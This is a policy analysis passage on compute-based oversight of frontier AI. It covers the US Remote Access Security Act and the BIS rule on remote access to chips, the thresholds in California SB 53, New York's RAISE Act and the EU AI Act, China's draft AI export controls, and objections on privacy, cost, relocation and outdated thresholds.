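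The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let the government apply export controls to remote use that could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

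The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows that the site will supply significant compute to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore controls rentals by licensing chip shipments, without declaring that renting is itself an export.

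The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For H100s running at 16 bits, the threshold is about

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 16} = 750 \text{ chips}$$

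Running at 40% of peak performance, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ operations, so the export rule covers far smaller customers than the safety laws do. The safety laws count the total computation a model has used, but the export rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, so a data centre can apply it before training starts.

The rule deals with two weaknesses of simpler customer checks. Data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. US government guidance from May 2026 had already tied controls on chip shipments to the parent company's nationality, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. The rule also adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network.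 It is less clear how the rule treats capacity that one customer rents from two unconnected companies.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". The rule also covers chips already abroad when their use changes, and a data centre could argue that starting to serve a new tenant is not a transfer of the chip. The office of Senator McCormick (2025), a sponsor of the Senate bill, said in December 2025 that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. The sponsors' words could help anyone who challenges the rule in court, and the bill would give the rule a firmer legal basis.

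Under a separate rule from January 2026, exporters can seek case-by-case approval to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China itself. They must certify, among other things, that they have know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. US law now requires more information about the customers of a data centre in Malaysia than about those of one in Tennessee, because export law deals with foreign access rather than the safety of American models.

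### AI laws in California, New York and the EU

Three laws apply to frontier developers whether they own their chips or rent them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for one model | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP |
| How affiliates count | Their revenue is added to the developer's; heavier duties apply above $500 million a year | Same as California | No revenue test |
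| Deadline for reporting | Serious safety incidents within 15 days | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model has passed or will pass the threshold |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The compute thresholds in California and the EU apply to a model's total training compute, including fine-tuning, regardless of how many suppliers hosted the work. A developer that counts honestly therefore cannot bring a model below the threshold by splitting the training between two providers. European Commission guidance allows a developer to estimate the total from the hardware it used or from the size of the model and its training data.

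California and New York count affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's own, but not affiliates' compute. A small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by having no sales of its own. Affiliation depends on control, and Amazon and Google hold almost no votes in Anthropic, so their revenue probably does not count as Anthropic's. Anthropic's own revenue is still well above the $500 million threshold.

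The revenue test also has a weakness, because a start-up can spend its investors' money on compute long before it sells much. Reflection AI, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute. A developer like this with revenue below $500 million would have only the lighter duties in California, however large its training runs.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that used more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million of compute. It valued compute at average cloud prices, so cheap chips from an affiliate would not have lowered the total. It would also have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 left out the duties on cluster operators.

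These laws differ in when they reveal who is training what. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, and large developers to provide regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. It does not require notice that a training run has begun. The EU rule can require notice earlier, because a developer that has reserved 100,000 chips for a month knows in advance that it will pass the threshold. But it concerns models for the European market, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to a model it never plans to offer there.

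A bipartisan congressional draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress overrode those laws without creating a federal reporting duty, US officials would know less about AI training in the United States than they do now.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

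The draft affects rented compute because a Chinese developer that uses a foreign data centre has to put its model there. The developer could then need both a US licence for the data centre's chips and a Chinese licence for the model. Safety would not be either government's main concern, but each would learn something about where large Chinese models run.

### Objections to oversight through compute

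Privacy is a weaker objection at this scale because, as Heim and colleagues note, data-protection law mainly protects individuals, while the customers in question are a small number of companies. Egan and Heim add that providers already know how much compute each customer uses. But a customer that accepts this may still not want a government to have the information, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of government overreach. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the network records that separate training from inference could show how a developer works, although total chip-hours reveal little. A sensible scheme would collect the totals routinely and the network records only when the totals did not match the developer's report.

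The cost should also be modest if the threshold is high. Renting 28 million H100-hours at $3 an hour costs about $83 million, and a provider can afford to check a customer spending that much. Complying with the new export rule will cost more per dollar of rent, because its threshold of 750 H100s corresponds to about $20 million a year and tracing the ultimate owner of a foreign customer can take real work.

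A more serious objection is that developers will move. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on Chinese use of US clouds partly because customers would go elsewhere, and American companies would lose business and no longer see what those customers were doing. Use of chips has already shifted abroad in response to gaps in the rules. According to The Next Web, one unnamed industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies outside China. Although this is a single person's estimate, the US government took the problem seriously enough to write a new rule.

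Moving to owned hardware is slow and expensive. It would free a developer from a know-your-customer rule for clouds, but not from SB 53 or the EU AI Act, which apply to developers whether they rent or own their hardware. Moving abroad is harder to prevent. US rules can cover American chips in other countries, but they are much less enforceable against a cluster of Chinese chips in an uncooperative country. Heim and colleagues therefore think their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

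Oversight through providers could also strengthen the largest cloud companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for know-your-customer methods in AI. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected only a limited effect on competition because few providers and customers would be involved. Since then, Amazon and Google have put far more money into Anthropic, and SpaceX has begun renting computing power to Anthropic while competing with it. Concerns about competition are now a stronger argument against requiring providers to study their customers' work, but a much weaker one against requiring them to report total chip-hours to a government agency.

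Finally, a fixed threshold goes out of date. When Biden signed his order in 2023, no publicly known model had been trained with $10^{26}$ operations. Training Grok 4 took about five times as many. All of Colossus 2, running at 40% of peak, could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about two days. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, one in July 2027, two years after Grok 4's release, would use more than 100 times the threshold. The law would then cover many models well behind the frontier. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they can let a model below the threshold match an older one far above it.

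Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The European Commission can act faster because it can change the threshold itself. It can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough.
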